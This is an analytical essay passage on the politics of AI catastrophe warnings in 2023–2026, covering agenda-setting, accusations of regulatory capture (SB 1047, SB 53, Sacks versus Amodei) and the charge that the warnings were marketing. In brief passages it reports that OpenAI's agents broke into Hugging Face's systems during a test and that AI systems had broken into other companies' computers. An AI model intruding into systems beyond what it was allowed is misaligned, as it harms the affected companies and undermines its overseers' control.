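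ChatGPT explains why governments talked about AI in 2023 better than it explains why they talked about catastrophe. Using a chatbot to write a letter gives people more reason to think about jobs or cheating in schools than about human survival. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which governments have at different times treated as a source of jobs and tax, a legal product that adults may choose, and an epidemic. People had to argue for each of these views because the facts about tobacco did not settle which would prevail. In 2023, people who feared AI similarly had to argue for their view of a product that most users found entertaining.

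The technology also changed some makers' minds. By the time Hinton left Google, he thought machines were much closer to human intelligence than he had previously believed. ChatGPT and its rivals may therefore have influenced governments partly by alarming the scientists whom governments trusted, which makes the effect of the warnings difficult to separate from the effect of the technology.

Hinton's warnings and the open letter are two of the usual alternatives to the company heads as explanations for government attention, and both came before the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement. Hinton kept up his campaign for years. In a Lords debate soon after he won a Nobel Prize in October 2024, a peer recalled talking to him in the House about the risk of losing control of AI (House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI*). The peer began by hoping not to be thought "off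 with the fairies", so fear of ridicule had not quite disappeared. But Hinton was a maker himself, so if he persuaded officials, that would still be a case of a maker's warning working. The letter is more clearly a separate explanation, since it came mostly from outside the leading laboratories.

The remaining rival explanation is a network of advisers and non-profits that philanthropists had funded before 2023. Much of it belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do most good and treats preventing human extinction as a priority. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, write that predictions of AI disaster shape the movement's funding and policy priorities. Politico reported in autumn 2023 that people with ties to the movement were advising Sunak's government. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly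 by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Future of Life Institute had its own fortune of more than $600 million, which the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin had donated in 2021, well before the March 2023 letter. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* dates the donation to 2024, when it became widely known.

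These networks closely resemble Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, since they had studied the problem for years and had proposals ready when officials began to ask. Outside advocates also deserve part of the credit for the makers' best-known warning, because they persuaded the company heads to sign it. But the networks were not fully separate from the makers. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety and had made a large early grant to OpenAI.

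In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, suggested that anyone who wanted a large amount of computing power should first have to show that they would use it responsibly, and that companies should label the faked media their systems produced. Altman had proposed licences, and the open letter had proposed a pause. Kingdon's conditions for a proposal's survival help to explain which proposals went furthest that year. A summit cost little, brought its host prestige and offended hardly anyone. A six-month pause would have been hard to verify, and companies and many politicians opposed it.

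### Where catastrophe did not take hold

Catastrophic risk got much less attention in some places that had heard the same warnings. The best figures come from Sweden, where *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces in leading newspapers. The search found 318 articles that mentioned AI and were published between 2000 and 25 October 2023, of which 74 were really about it. Three coders with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science divided these among themselves and classified each by whether its main argument concerned a long-term risk (hypothetical dangers or threats to humanity's existence), a concrete short-term risk, or no risk at all.

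Only 11 of the 74 articles were about long-term risk, while 31 were about short-term risk and 32 were about neither. Academics wrote eight of the 11, company staff wrote one, and the two groups wrote the other two together. One mathematician wrote four of the 11. None of the 14 articles by politicians discussed long-term risk, and neither did any by academic computer scientists. The number of articles rose sharply after January 2023, mostly because people wrote more about short-term risks.

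The Swedish sample is small, one person judged each article, and some of the totals by type of author do not add up. It also ends a week before Bletchley and does not cover what ministers discussed in private. Even so, no politician wrote any of the long-term pieces. Swedish politicians could read about ChatGPT, the open letter and the extinction statement as easily as British ones, so neither the product nor the warnings were enough to make them write about catastrophe. British ministers had other reasons to take it up. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and Sunak hoped to lead an international discussion.

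The press had written about AI's risks before 2023, but generally not about catastrophe. Bruinsma and colleagues cite an earlier study of mainly American news, in which 47 percent of the articles centred on AI explicitly addressed risks. The study grouped these risks under cybercrime and cyberwar, false information, surveillance and biased data. They appeared less often in 2020 and 2021, the last years of the sample. Bruinsma and colleagues also cite a study of English-language news about generative AI, which found that coverage rose and fell with major releases and policy debates.

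The events of 2023 affected the European Union's AI Act but did not put it on the agenda. The EU reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023. By then, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), it had been drafting and negotiating the law for more than two years. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit scholars who study bias, surveillance and other present harms with informing the Act. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

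Wiaterek argues in *New Global Governance Window* that rich countries dominated the new international discussions and that poorer ones risked remaining at the margins. Several developing countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Britain had chosen its subject. A government whose citizens have little access to computing power may reasonably care more about obtaining AI than about restraining the most advanced models. This is why Guterres presented AI partly as a tool against poverty and hunger. At the Security Council debate, Russia's representative questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

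Even in Britain, a House of Lords committee on large language models considered the warnings of existential risk and decided that the question was not urgent. Its chair opened one session by asking the chief scientist of the AI company Cohere how to weigh the models' limited risks against existential risk (UK Parliament). According to the peer who had spoken to Hinton, the committee eventually reported a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risks, but not within three years.

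### How much credit do the makers deserve?

Makers such as Shane Legg and Sam Altman had warned about AI years before ChatGPT, without effect on governments. Officials began to listen because of ChatGPT, which would probably have brought AI to their attention in 2023 whatever the company heads had said.

The makers had more influence over which dangers officials discussed. Ministers announced Britain's taskforce in April, before the Downing Street meeting, largely to help the country build and use advanced AI. By November they had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, whose main job was to test models for dangerous capabilities. ChatGPT's popularity alone would not have required that change. Company heads, Hinton and the philanthropic network had all been urging governments to look for such capabilities, and only the companies could offer access to the models.

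The heads of the AI companies may have influenced governments mainly by not denying the danger, although Yann LeCun of Meta did deny it. Perhaps the fairest comparison is with a 2023 in which ChatGPT appeared, Hinton resigned and the open letter came out, but the company heads said nothing or called the fears absurd. Officials would still have heard about catastrophe from eminent scientists, but they would also have heard the industry deny it, as officials had in the early years of the dispute over CFCs. A cautious minister could then have waited for the experts to agree. Nobody can test this, but it fits the British and UN cases better than the idea that a 22-word statement changed governments' minds.

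The evidence of the makers' influence is strongest at the UN, where Guterres chose to cite them repeatedly. In Britain they had direct access to the prime minister at the right time, but his government already had its own reasons to act. Their influence is much harder to find in the European Union's law, and in the American executive order it is visible mainly in the reporting rules for the largest models. British government papers from April and May 2023 would help settle the question, particularly any that record when Sunak decided on a summit and who wanted the words "existential threats" in the joint statement.

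## Were the warnings a bid for regulatory capture?

Critics of the 2023 warnings often say that the company heads wanted rules that would keep competitors out. If so, the warnings were not statements against interest. The companies' later conduct gives this charge only limited support. A company hoping to shut out competitors should have welcomed strict laws, but most of them resisted or tried to weaken the laws that legislators wrote, even those that spared small firms. Their lobbying looks more like another kind of capture, in which an industry praises regulation in general and works to keep it weak. Anthropic is the hardest to classify, because it supported some of these laws and by late 2026 was asking for much stronger ones.

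### How a company can gain from its own regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. A government can keep out new competitors or fix prices, which companies cannot easily do themselves. The companies are few and have a lot at stake, so they organise, while each customer loses too little to notice. The Townhall opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and in 40 years never approved a new major airline.

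Scholars now use the term more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". That would cover almost all successful lobbying. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest because industry influenced the people who made it. Under this definition, successful lobbying for a good law is not capture, but successful lobbying to prevent one is.

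*Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is most likely where a technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the companies do. All of this is true of AI. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the leading companies for it, and those companies have their own interests.

A company can gain from a rule even when the rule costs it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in a 1983 paper, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. If the rule burdens competitors more, the company may be able to raise its prices or take their customers. As an invented example, suppose a law makes every AI company spend $20 million a year on safety audits, and customers pay $100 a year. A company with 100 million customers spends 20 cents per customer on audits. A start-up with one million customers spends $20 per customer, a fifth of its revenue.

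In a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle explained how regulations find support. Baptists in the American South wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol that day. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same law because the shops were their competition. The two groups had no need to conspire. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers made money from it. The bootleggers' profit made the Baptists' case for closing the shops neither stronger nor weaker.

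### Companies that asked for rules

*What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, from the partisan newsletter Malone News, compares the AI companies with the big Chicago meatpackers of the 1900s. The packers had supported federal inspection since 1891, when it reopened European markets that had restricted American meat over sanitary concerns. Congress extended inspection in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public. The packers mostly fought over who would pay, and they won, so taxpayers kept paying the inspectors. Smaller competitors took on new compliance costs, and Americans got inspected meat.

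DuPont is a closer parallel, because it sold a product with a catastrophic risk. In 1986, after resisting controls on CFCs for a decade, the company said it would support international limits. Its chemists knew of possible substitutes, but DuPont had cut back its research on them at the start of the 1980s because they would cost more and customers would not buy them while CFCs stayed cheap and legal. International limits would create a market for substitutes that few other companies could supply. In March 1988, after an international panel of scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

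James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 paper, *There's Money in the Air*, that DuPont's commercial interests explain much of this change. The scientific evidence had also become far stronger since 1985, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Even if DuPont acted for profit, the resulting treaty was not a mistake, because it almost ended the production of CFCs and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

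Philip Morris sold about half of America's cigarettes when it backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-selling brand. The law restricted advertising, which a little-known brand needs more than a famous one, and made new cigarettes harder to introduce. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids knew what Philip Morris stood to gain and still supported the bill.

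Facebook is a weaker example. In March 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called in the Washington Post for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Facebook was under investigation over its handling of users' data, and it could afford to comply with new rules more easily than a small competitor. But Congress passed no general privacy law, so the company can have gained little beyond goodwill and perhaps some time, and it may have been content with that.

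### The accusation, from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, within weeks of Sam Altman's Senate testimony, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's theory to the AI companies in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if the government allowed only a few approved companies to sell AI. That October, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of trying to capture regulation of the industry.

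Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, thought a handful of companies already had too much power over AI. She pointed out that the executives who signed warnings could stop building the systems if they wanted to. She was also suspicious of companies that promoted "open" AI, and in August 2023 she and two co-authors argued that some of them used the term to win favourable treatment from regulators.

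Her suspicion was reasonable, because several of the accusers had money at stake. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away, and Andreessen's start-ups would have had to compete with any government-approved company. For this reason, Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture, citing both men as examples.

Andreessen later said that members of the Biden administration had told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", according to PJ Media's opinion column *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026). This is his recollection of private meetings, and he said he was paraphrasing parts of it. Even if accurate, it shows what some officials expected, not what the companies had asked for.

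David Sacks, another venture capitalist, became the most prominent accuser while he was President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) repeats the phrase with approval. Sacks had been more measured that May, when he called loss of control and widespread unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. By August 2026 he was comparing Amodei's idea of a federal testing body to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for their licences.

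Sacks made his best argument on 13 September 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had agreed. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the two men to go ahead, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly on the most capable models and needed nobody's permission. If they insisted on their preferred regulations first, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Whittaker had made much the same point three years earlier from the opposite political direction.

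The companies answer that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not, and that an agreement among competitors to slow down together could break antitrust law. This is why Amodei wanted the government to mediate. Sacks had already accused them of pretending to need an exemption so that they could "form a cartel". His worry is fair, because an agreement to delay new products would look the same from outside whether its purpose was safety or profit. The companies' argument is also weaker for a duopoly than it would be for one company among ten.

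On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked Congress for mandatory audits and a power to block dangerous models, and Sacks again called this regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that audits and risk assessments were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and reports his objection that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

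Townhall had taken the argument about fixed costs further in September. An audit costs about the same however many customers a company has, but liability for harm grows with the number of people who use the product. A large company that wanted cheap regulation would therefore ask for audits and keep quiet about liability. The column observed that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. It also noted that Anthropic had never made an annual profit, which would make protection from competitors especially valuable.

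The same column argued that the Baptists and the bootleggers have the same backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and have also given heavily to groups that campaign on AI safety. Their investments give them a financial interest in the outcome, but this does not show that profit came first, because Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic was founded in 2021. Someone who feared AI might well have funded both campaigners and a company that promised to be careful.

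### What the companies asked for

The 2023 proposals would have exempted almost every small company. Less than a week after Altman proposed licences to the Senate, he and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that nobody should need a licence or an audit to build a model below a certain capability threshold.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published that July, set out a more detailed plan. Its 24 authors, who did not speak for their employers, included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and think-tank researchers. The paper proposed that governments help set safety standards, require companies to register and report their most advanced work, and enforce the standards. Enforcement could range from voluntary certificates to fines and, at the strictest, licences to release or even develop a model.

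Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and would be an excessive burden on the models of 2023. They suggested that governments subsidise smaller organisations' compliance costs. They also warned that regulators who understand less than the companies are easier to capture, so governments should hire experts, consult a wide range of groups and make officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. They added that even well-informed regulation can strengthen established companies and that this "should be actively combated". A company planning capture might say the same for cover, so the passage does not prove good faith. But a government that adopted these safeguards would be harder to capture.

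Exempting small companies changes which companies the invented audit law burdens. If the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the start-up with one million customers pays nothing. It starts to pay when it reaches five million customers, at $4 each, against 20 cents each for the company with 100 million. The law therefore burdens a company that has just grown large enough to be a serious competitor. At the frontier, however, the cost of training a model is already a much greater obstacle to competitors. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

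An exemption based on size helps open models much less, and those were what Ng and LeCun cared about. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly if it turned out to be dangerous, "for example by not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe". A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, so this advice would restrict Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, more than OpenAI. It would also affect the small companies that build on Meta's models. Ng and LeCun had identified a real commercial advantage for companies that keep their models private. Whether that advantage is unfair depends on whether releasing a powerful model openly is more dangerous, which can't be determined from the companies' motives.

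### What they did when legislators wrote laws

OpenAI was lobbying the European Union before Altman testified in Washington. In 2022 it told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents Time reported in June 2023. It wanted the AI Act's strictest duties to apply to particular uses of a model and not to general-purpose models as such, and the European Parliament's version broadly did this. Altman was not quite contradicting himself, since he had always said licences were for future models. But OpenAI gave up very little by asking for strict rules on products it had not yet built while resisting them for the products it sold.

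California's Senate Bill 1047 was the clearest test of the companies' intentions. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Very few start-ups spend that much, so a leading company that wanted a barrier against small competitors had little reason to fear the bill. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication, reported that Google, OpenAI and Meta all "came out hard against" it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

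Anthropic instead asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024. It wanted to remove a proposed state agency for frontier models and most penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, and to hold companies responsible if a catastrophe followed from poor precautions. After the legislature had made some of these changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", although he was not certain, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). This does not fit the usual accusation, because a company that wanted the state to shut out competitors would have welcomed an agency and inspections in advance. Nor was Anthropic trying to avoid liability, since it suggested relying on it. Its requests could instead support the complaint that it helped to weaken the only strong bill on offer.

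Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups had opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The committee proposed limiting the bill to developers with revenue above $100 million, to avoid overburdening start-ups. Later amendments reserved the main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another Assembly analysis. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

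A $1 million penalty is unlikely to drive out a competitor or worry a large company. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Legislators soften bills for many reasons, so the changes do not prove that companies dictated them, but they are the changes an industry seeking a weak law would want.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said the law would formalise things it already did. This could be a mild way of raising rivals' costs. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new expense while their competitors have to catch up. SB 53 left small developers almost untouched, so any advantage Anthropic gained this way would have been over other very large developers, which could easily have afforded to publish a safety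 plan.

The companies also divided over federal law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI developers from state laws. That May, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for the United States to require government approval before companies released AI systems, and Altman called it "disastrous". Two years earlier he had himself asked the Senate to require licences. Altman might reply that Cruz was asking about Europe's rules, not licences for a few dangerous models, but he did not repeat his request for such licences.

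The next month, Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times, as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. Sacks could reasonably object that complying with separate laws in fifty states is itself a fixed cost that hurts start-ups more than Anthropic. How strong that objection is depends on what the state laws contain, and California's law put its main duties on companies with large revenues.

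Companies and their executives have also paid for political campaigns, mostly against strict regulation. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI bill. Meta set up its own committees. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman's donations were personal, but it is hard to believe that OpenAI was seeking strict licensing while its president was paying to defeat a legislator who had written a much weaker law.

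OpenAI changed direction in September 2026, two months after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to the newsletter Malone News, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published an essay that called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. Its title began "The AI Policy Window Is Open", and its last section was headed "Use the window", which used John Kingdon's term as Kingdon meant it. The newsletter regards this as opportunism, but anyone who wanted a law would also act this way after a public scandal.

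### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, including a congressional staffer, academics and people at American and European think tanks. None of them then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to gain an advantage over competitors, and two of those thought it did not apply to AI developers at the time. Most did not believe that American AI policy was already captured.

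When the researchers also asked how companies exert influence, fifteen interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, thirteen direct advocacy, and ten the industry's influence on academics. The interviewees' examples of agenda-setting had little to do with extinction. Companies told officials that regulation would hand victory to China, steered discussion towards technical details that only they could master, and published voluntary safety policies that legislators might then use as the starting point for law. Wei and colleagues also found from press reports that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Their sample was small and partly recruited through personal referrals, and the interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047, which went much as most of the interviewees had feared.

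A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, appeared in June 2026. The study listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Two researchers read each article separately, then resolved disagreements by discussion. They found 249 instances in 89 of the articles. The most common arguments used to justify the companies' conduct were that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of articles) and that it is needless red tape (15 percent).

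The researchers say that these figures do not measure how much capture occurs, and there are good reasons to agree. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. The researchers had picked 25 of the articles for their subject, and lobbying appeared in 40 percent of those but in only 3 percent of the 75 sampled from Reuters. Some of the mechanisms, such as disregarding copyright law, are misconduct that many people would not call capture.

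The study is still useful for judging motive. Birhane and colleagues, who are severe critics of the industry, grouped the arguments they found into eleven types. All eleven either oppose regulation, ask governments to delay it, or prefer voluntary pledges, and none is that AI is so dangerous that only a few companies should build it. The researchers may not have been looking for that argument, since their list of mechanisms includes playing down risks but not exaggerating danger. But the articles covered the months around the Bletchley summit, when the accusation that companies were exploiting fear was at its height.

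### Rules that favour large companies and may still be worth having

Amodei answered the charge in an August 2026 post on X, calling the idea that regulation equals capture "an overly simplified picture of the world". He wrote that Anthropic had tried very hard to propose rules that would slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, usually by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Lawfare found the same theme in his earlier writing. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, but his claim holds up when checked against SB 1047 and SB 53.

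In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) defended regulation without relying on Amodei's good intentions. He accepted that big restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules than family restaurants do, but argued that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so losing one competitor would matter far more. But his general point holds, as it did for CFCs. An opponent of a rule has to show that it does more harm than good, not merely that somebody profits from it.

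The Obsolete Newsletter made a different defence in December 2024, arguing that if fear of extinction served the industry, its biggest companies should have spread it, but most of their leaders played it down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. As early as 2014, Zuckerberg had tried to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which the newsletter quotes, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would "do the world harm".

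This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it does not clear the companies that gave the warnings. Philip Morris's rivals opposed the 2009 tobacco law because it would help Philip Morris, and Meta may likewise have opposed strict AI rules because they would help OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's own opposition to SB 1047 is stronger evidence against regulatory capture, because the bill should have helped OpenAI if that theory were right.

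The charge against Anthropic has become more plausible over time. In 2024 it argued against a new regulator and against most enforcement before harm occurred. By November 2026 it wanted Congress to require outside audits and to let the government stop a model's release, which is much closer to the regulation Stigler described. Its proposals may have changed because the dangers had changed: AI systems had by then broken into other companies' computers. They may also have changed because Anthropic was now among the market leaders and had more to protect.

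The choice of auditors might help to tell these explanations apart. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as the kind of group that should have evaluators inside the companies. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that some of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator has reason to be lenient towards a client that pays it so much. Congress could avoid this problem by having the government choose the evaluators and charge the companies for them. Anthropic would then lose its influence over who inspected it, so its response to such a proposal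 would be better evidence of its motives than another warning.

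## Were the warnings marketing, or a distraction from present harms?

A company can profit from a warning even if no law follows. People who hear that a product might end humanity may conclude that it is extraordinarily powerful, and want to buy it or shares in its maker. Since early 2023, critics have accused AI companies of exploiting this. Many of them add that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. Critics usually make the two charges together, but each needs its own evidence because either could be true without the other.

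Fear may well help to sell AI to some buyers, but several founders worried that AI could be catastrophic before they had anything to sell. Experiments have found little sign that the public cares less about present harms after reading about the risk of extinction from AI. No comparable experiment has tested journalists, legislators or funders, whose choices matter more.

### How fear could sell a product

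Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. He thought academics and journalists often believed a technology company's boasts and merely presented them as dangers. If a firm claimed it could steer people's behaviour, for example, its critics agreed that it could. Vice, which interviewed Vinsel for a podcast, extended the idea to AI and to the companies selling it.

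Brian Merchant's Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023), written two months before the extinction statement, is still one of the fullest versions of the marketing charge. Merchant asked why Sam Altman would keep telling the public that his own product scared him, and answered that it was good for business. The warnings would make curious people try the chatbot and, more importantly, make managers buy it for fear that their competitors would. Merchant cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely for fear of missing out. Merchant doubted that $20 subscriptions would bring in much money, so he expected OpenAI to depend on deals with large companies.

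Merchant was wrong about the subscriptions. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Bloomberg in October 2024 that consumers supplied about three-quarters of its revenue. His point about managers is sound, but it explains talk of lost jobs better than talk of extinction. Managers have a reason to buy if they think a competitor will halve its wage bill, but not if they think everyone may die, except that a machine capable of killing everyone could presumably do office work too. Merchant's own examples included an OpenAI working paper which estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19 percent of jobs, a much more direct sales pitch than anything in the extinction statement.

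Warnings can also appeal to people other than customers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, listed what companies gain when people discuss existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. The discussion makes their technology look sophisticated, attracts recruits who want to do important work, and encourages investors. It can also bring regulation that favours the companies, which is the accusation of regulatory capture. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, concentrated on investors. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can check it in the present and investors keep putting money in. The extinction statement, which gave no date, fits this description. But Belsunces Gonçalves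 studied what industry leaders said, not why investors bought, so his paper explains how such a pitch could work without showing that it did.

The charge that the warnings were marketing returned in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Philip Ball argued in Prospect that enthusiasts and prophets of doom are closer than they appear, because both "proclaim the technology's awesome power". Serazio (2026) noted in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a company worth a trillion dollars needs to be selling something enormously powerful.

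### Worries from before the products

Shane Legg had voiced his fears by 2011, when DeepMind had nothing on sale, and Altman had voiced his by February 2015, before OpenAI existed. In June 2015, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, Altman predicted in public that AI would probably destroy the world, though some "great companies" would come first. David Krueger, an AI researcher, used this history when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that warnings of extinction were a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He said the concerns were decades old and that he had worked in the field for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic had existed. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

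The dates rule out the claim that the companies made up the danger to sell chatbots, but the worry could still have been commercially useful. OpenAI began in 2015 with a large grant from Elon Musk, who had been calling AI an existential threat, so the founders' concern helped them raise money years before ChatGPT. Merchant thought it also gave OpenAI a reputation as a group of cautious scientists, so journalists later scrutinized its claims less.

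Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, guessed that Altman believed what he wrote in 2015. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, and many people in Altman's circle had read it. Lovely's guess is plausible, but an ambitious founder in that circle would also have known which members had money to give.

### The executives who stayed calm

Lovely found that most technology chiefs played the danger down, which counts against the marketing charge as well as the charge of capture. Writing in late 2024, he collected public statements by the leaders of the nine technology firms then among the world's ten most valuable companies. By his calculation, those nine accounted for half the growth of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Musk was the only person then heading a very large technology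 firm who had said explicitly that AI might end humanity.

Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that fear of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical" when an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation when a television interviewer asked him about extinction, but he did not answer the question. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to Musk when he told CBS in 2023 that the downside was that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

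Lovely chose the quotations in his collection to support an argument rather than taking a poll. The collection also compares companies in different financial positions. Apple and Amazon were already profitable and did not need a dramatic story to attract capital, whereas OpenAI was losing money and had to keep raising more. The collection is therefore good evidence that the industry as a whole did not adopt fear as a sales strategy, but weaker evidence about OpenAI.

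Altman's own record can be read in two ways. In November 2023 he said that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in September 2024 he published an essay on the future of AI that specified only one downside, disruption to jobs. One of Lovely's readers objected that someone who had used the fear of extinction to win funding, then dropped it once safety became expensive, would behave this way. Lovely largely agreed that this could have happened, at least once, but he preferred the explanation that investors, lawyers and regulators put more pressure on founders as their companies grew. On either account, Altman had decided by 2024 that talk of extinction was no longer helping OpenAI.

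Coxon described the same caution from inside. In a passage that the public broadcaster TPT quoted, he wrote that executives and senior researchers often choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies were understating their worries. He is one witness, but Evan Hubinger, a colleague who still worked at Anthropic and led its research on making AI systems do what people intend, supported him on the main point. Newport, a critic of such claims, quoted Hubinger as writing that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligent system, which seems unlikely to have been an attempt to impress customers.

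### What Anthropic told investors

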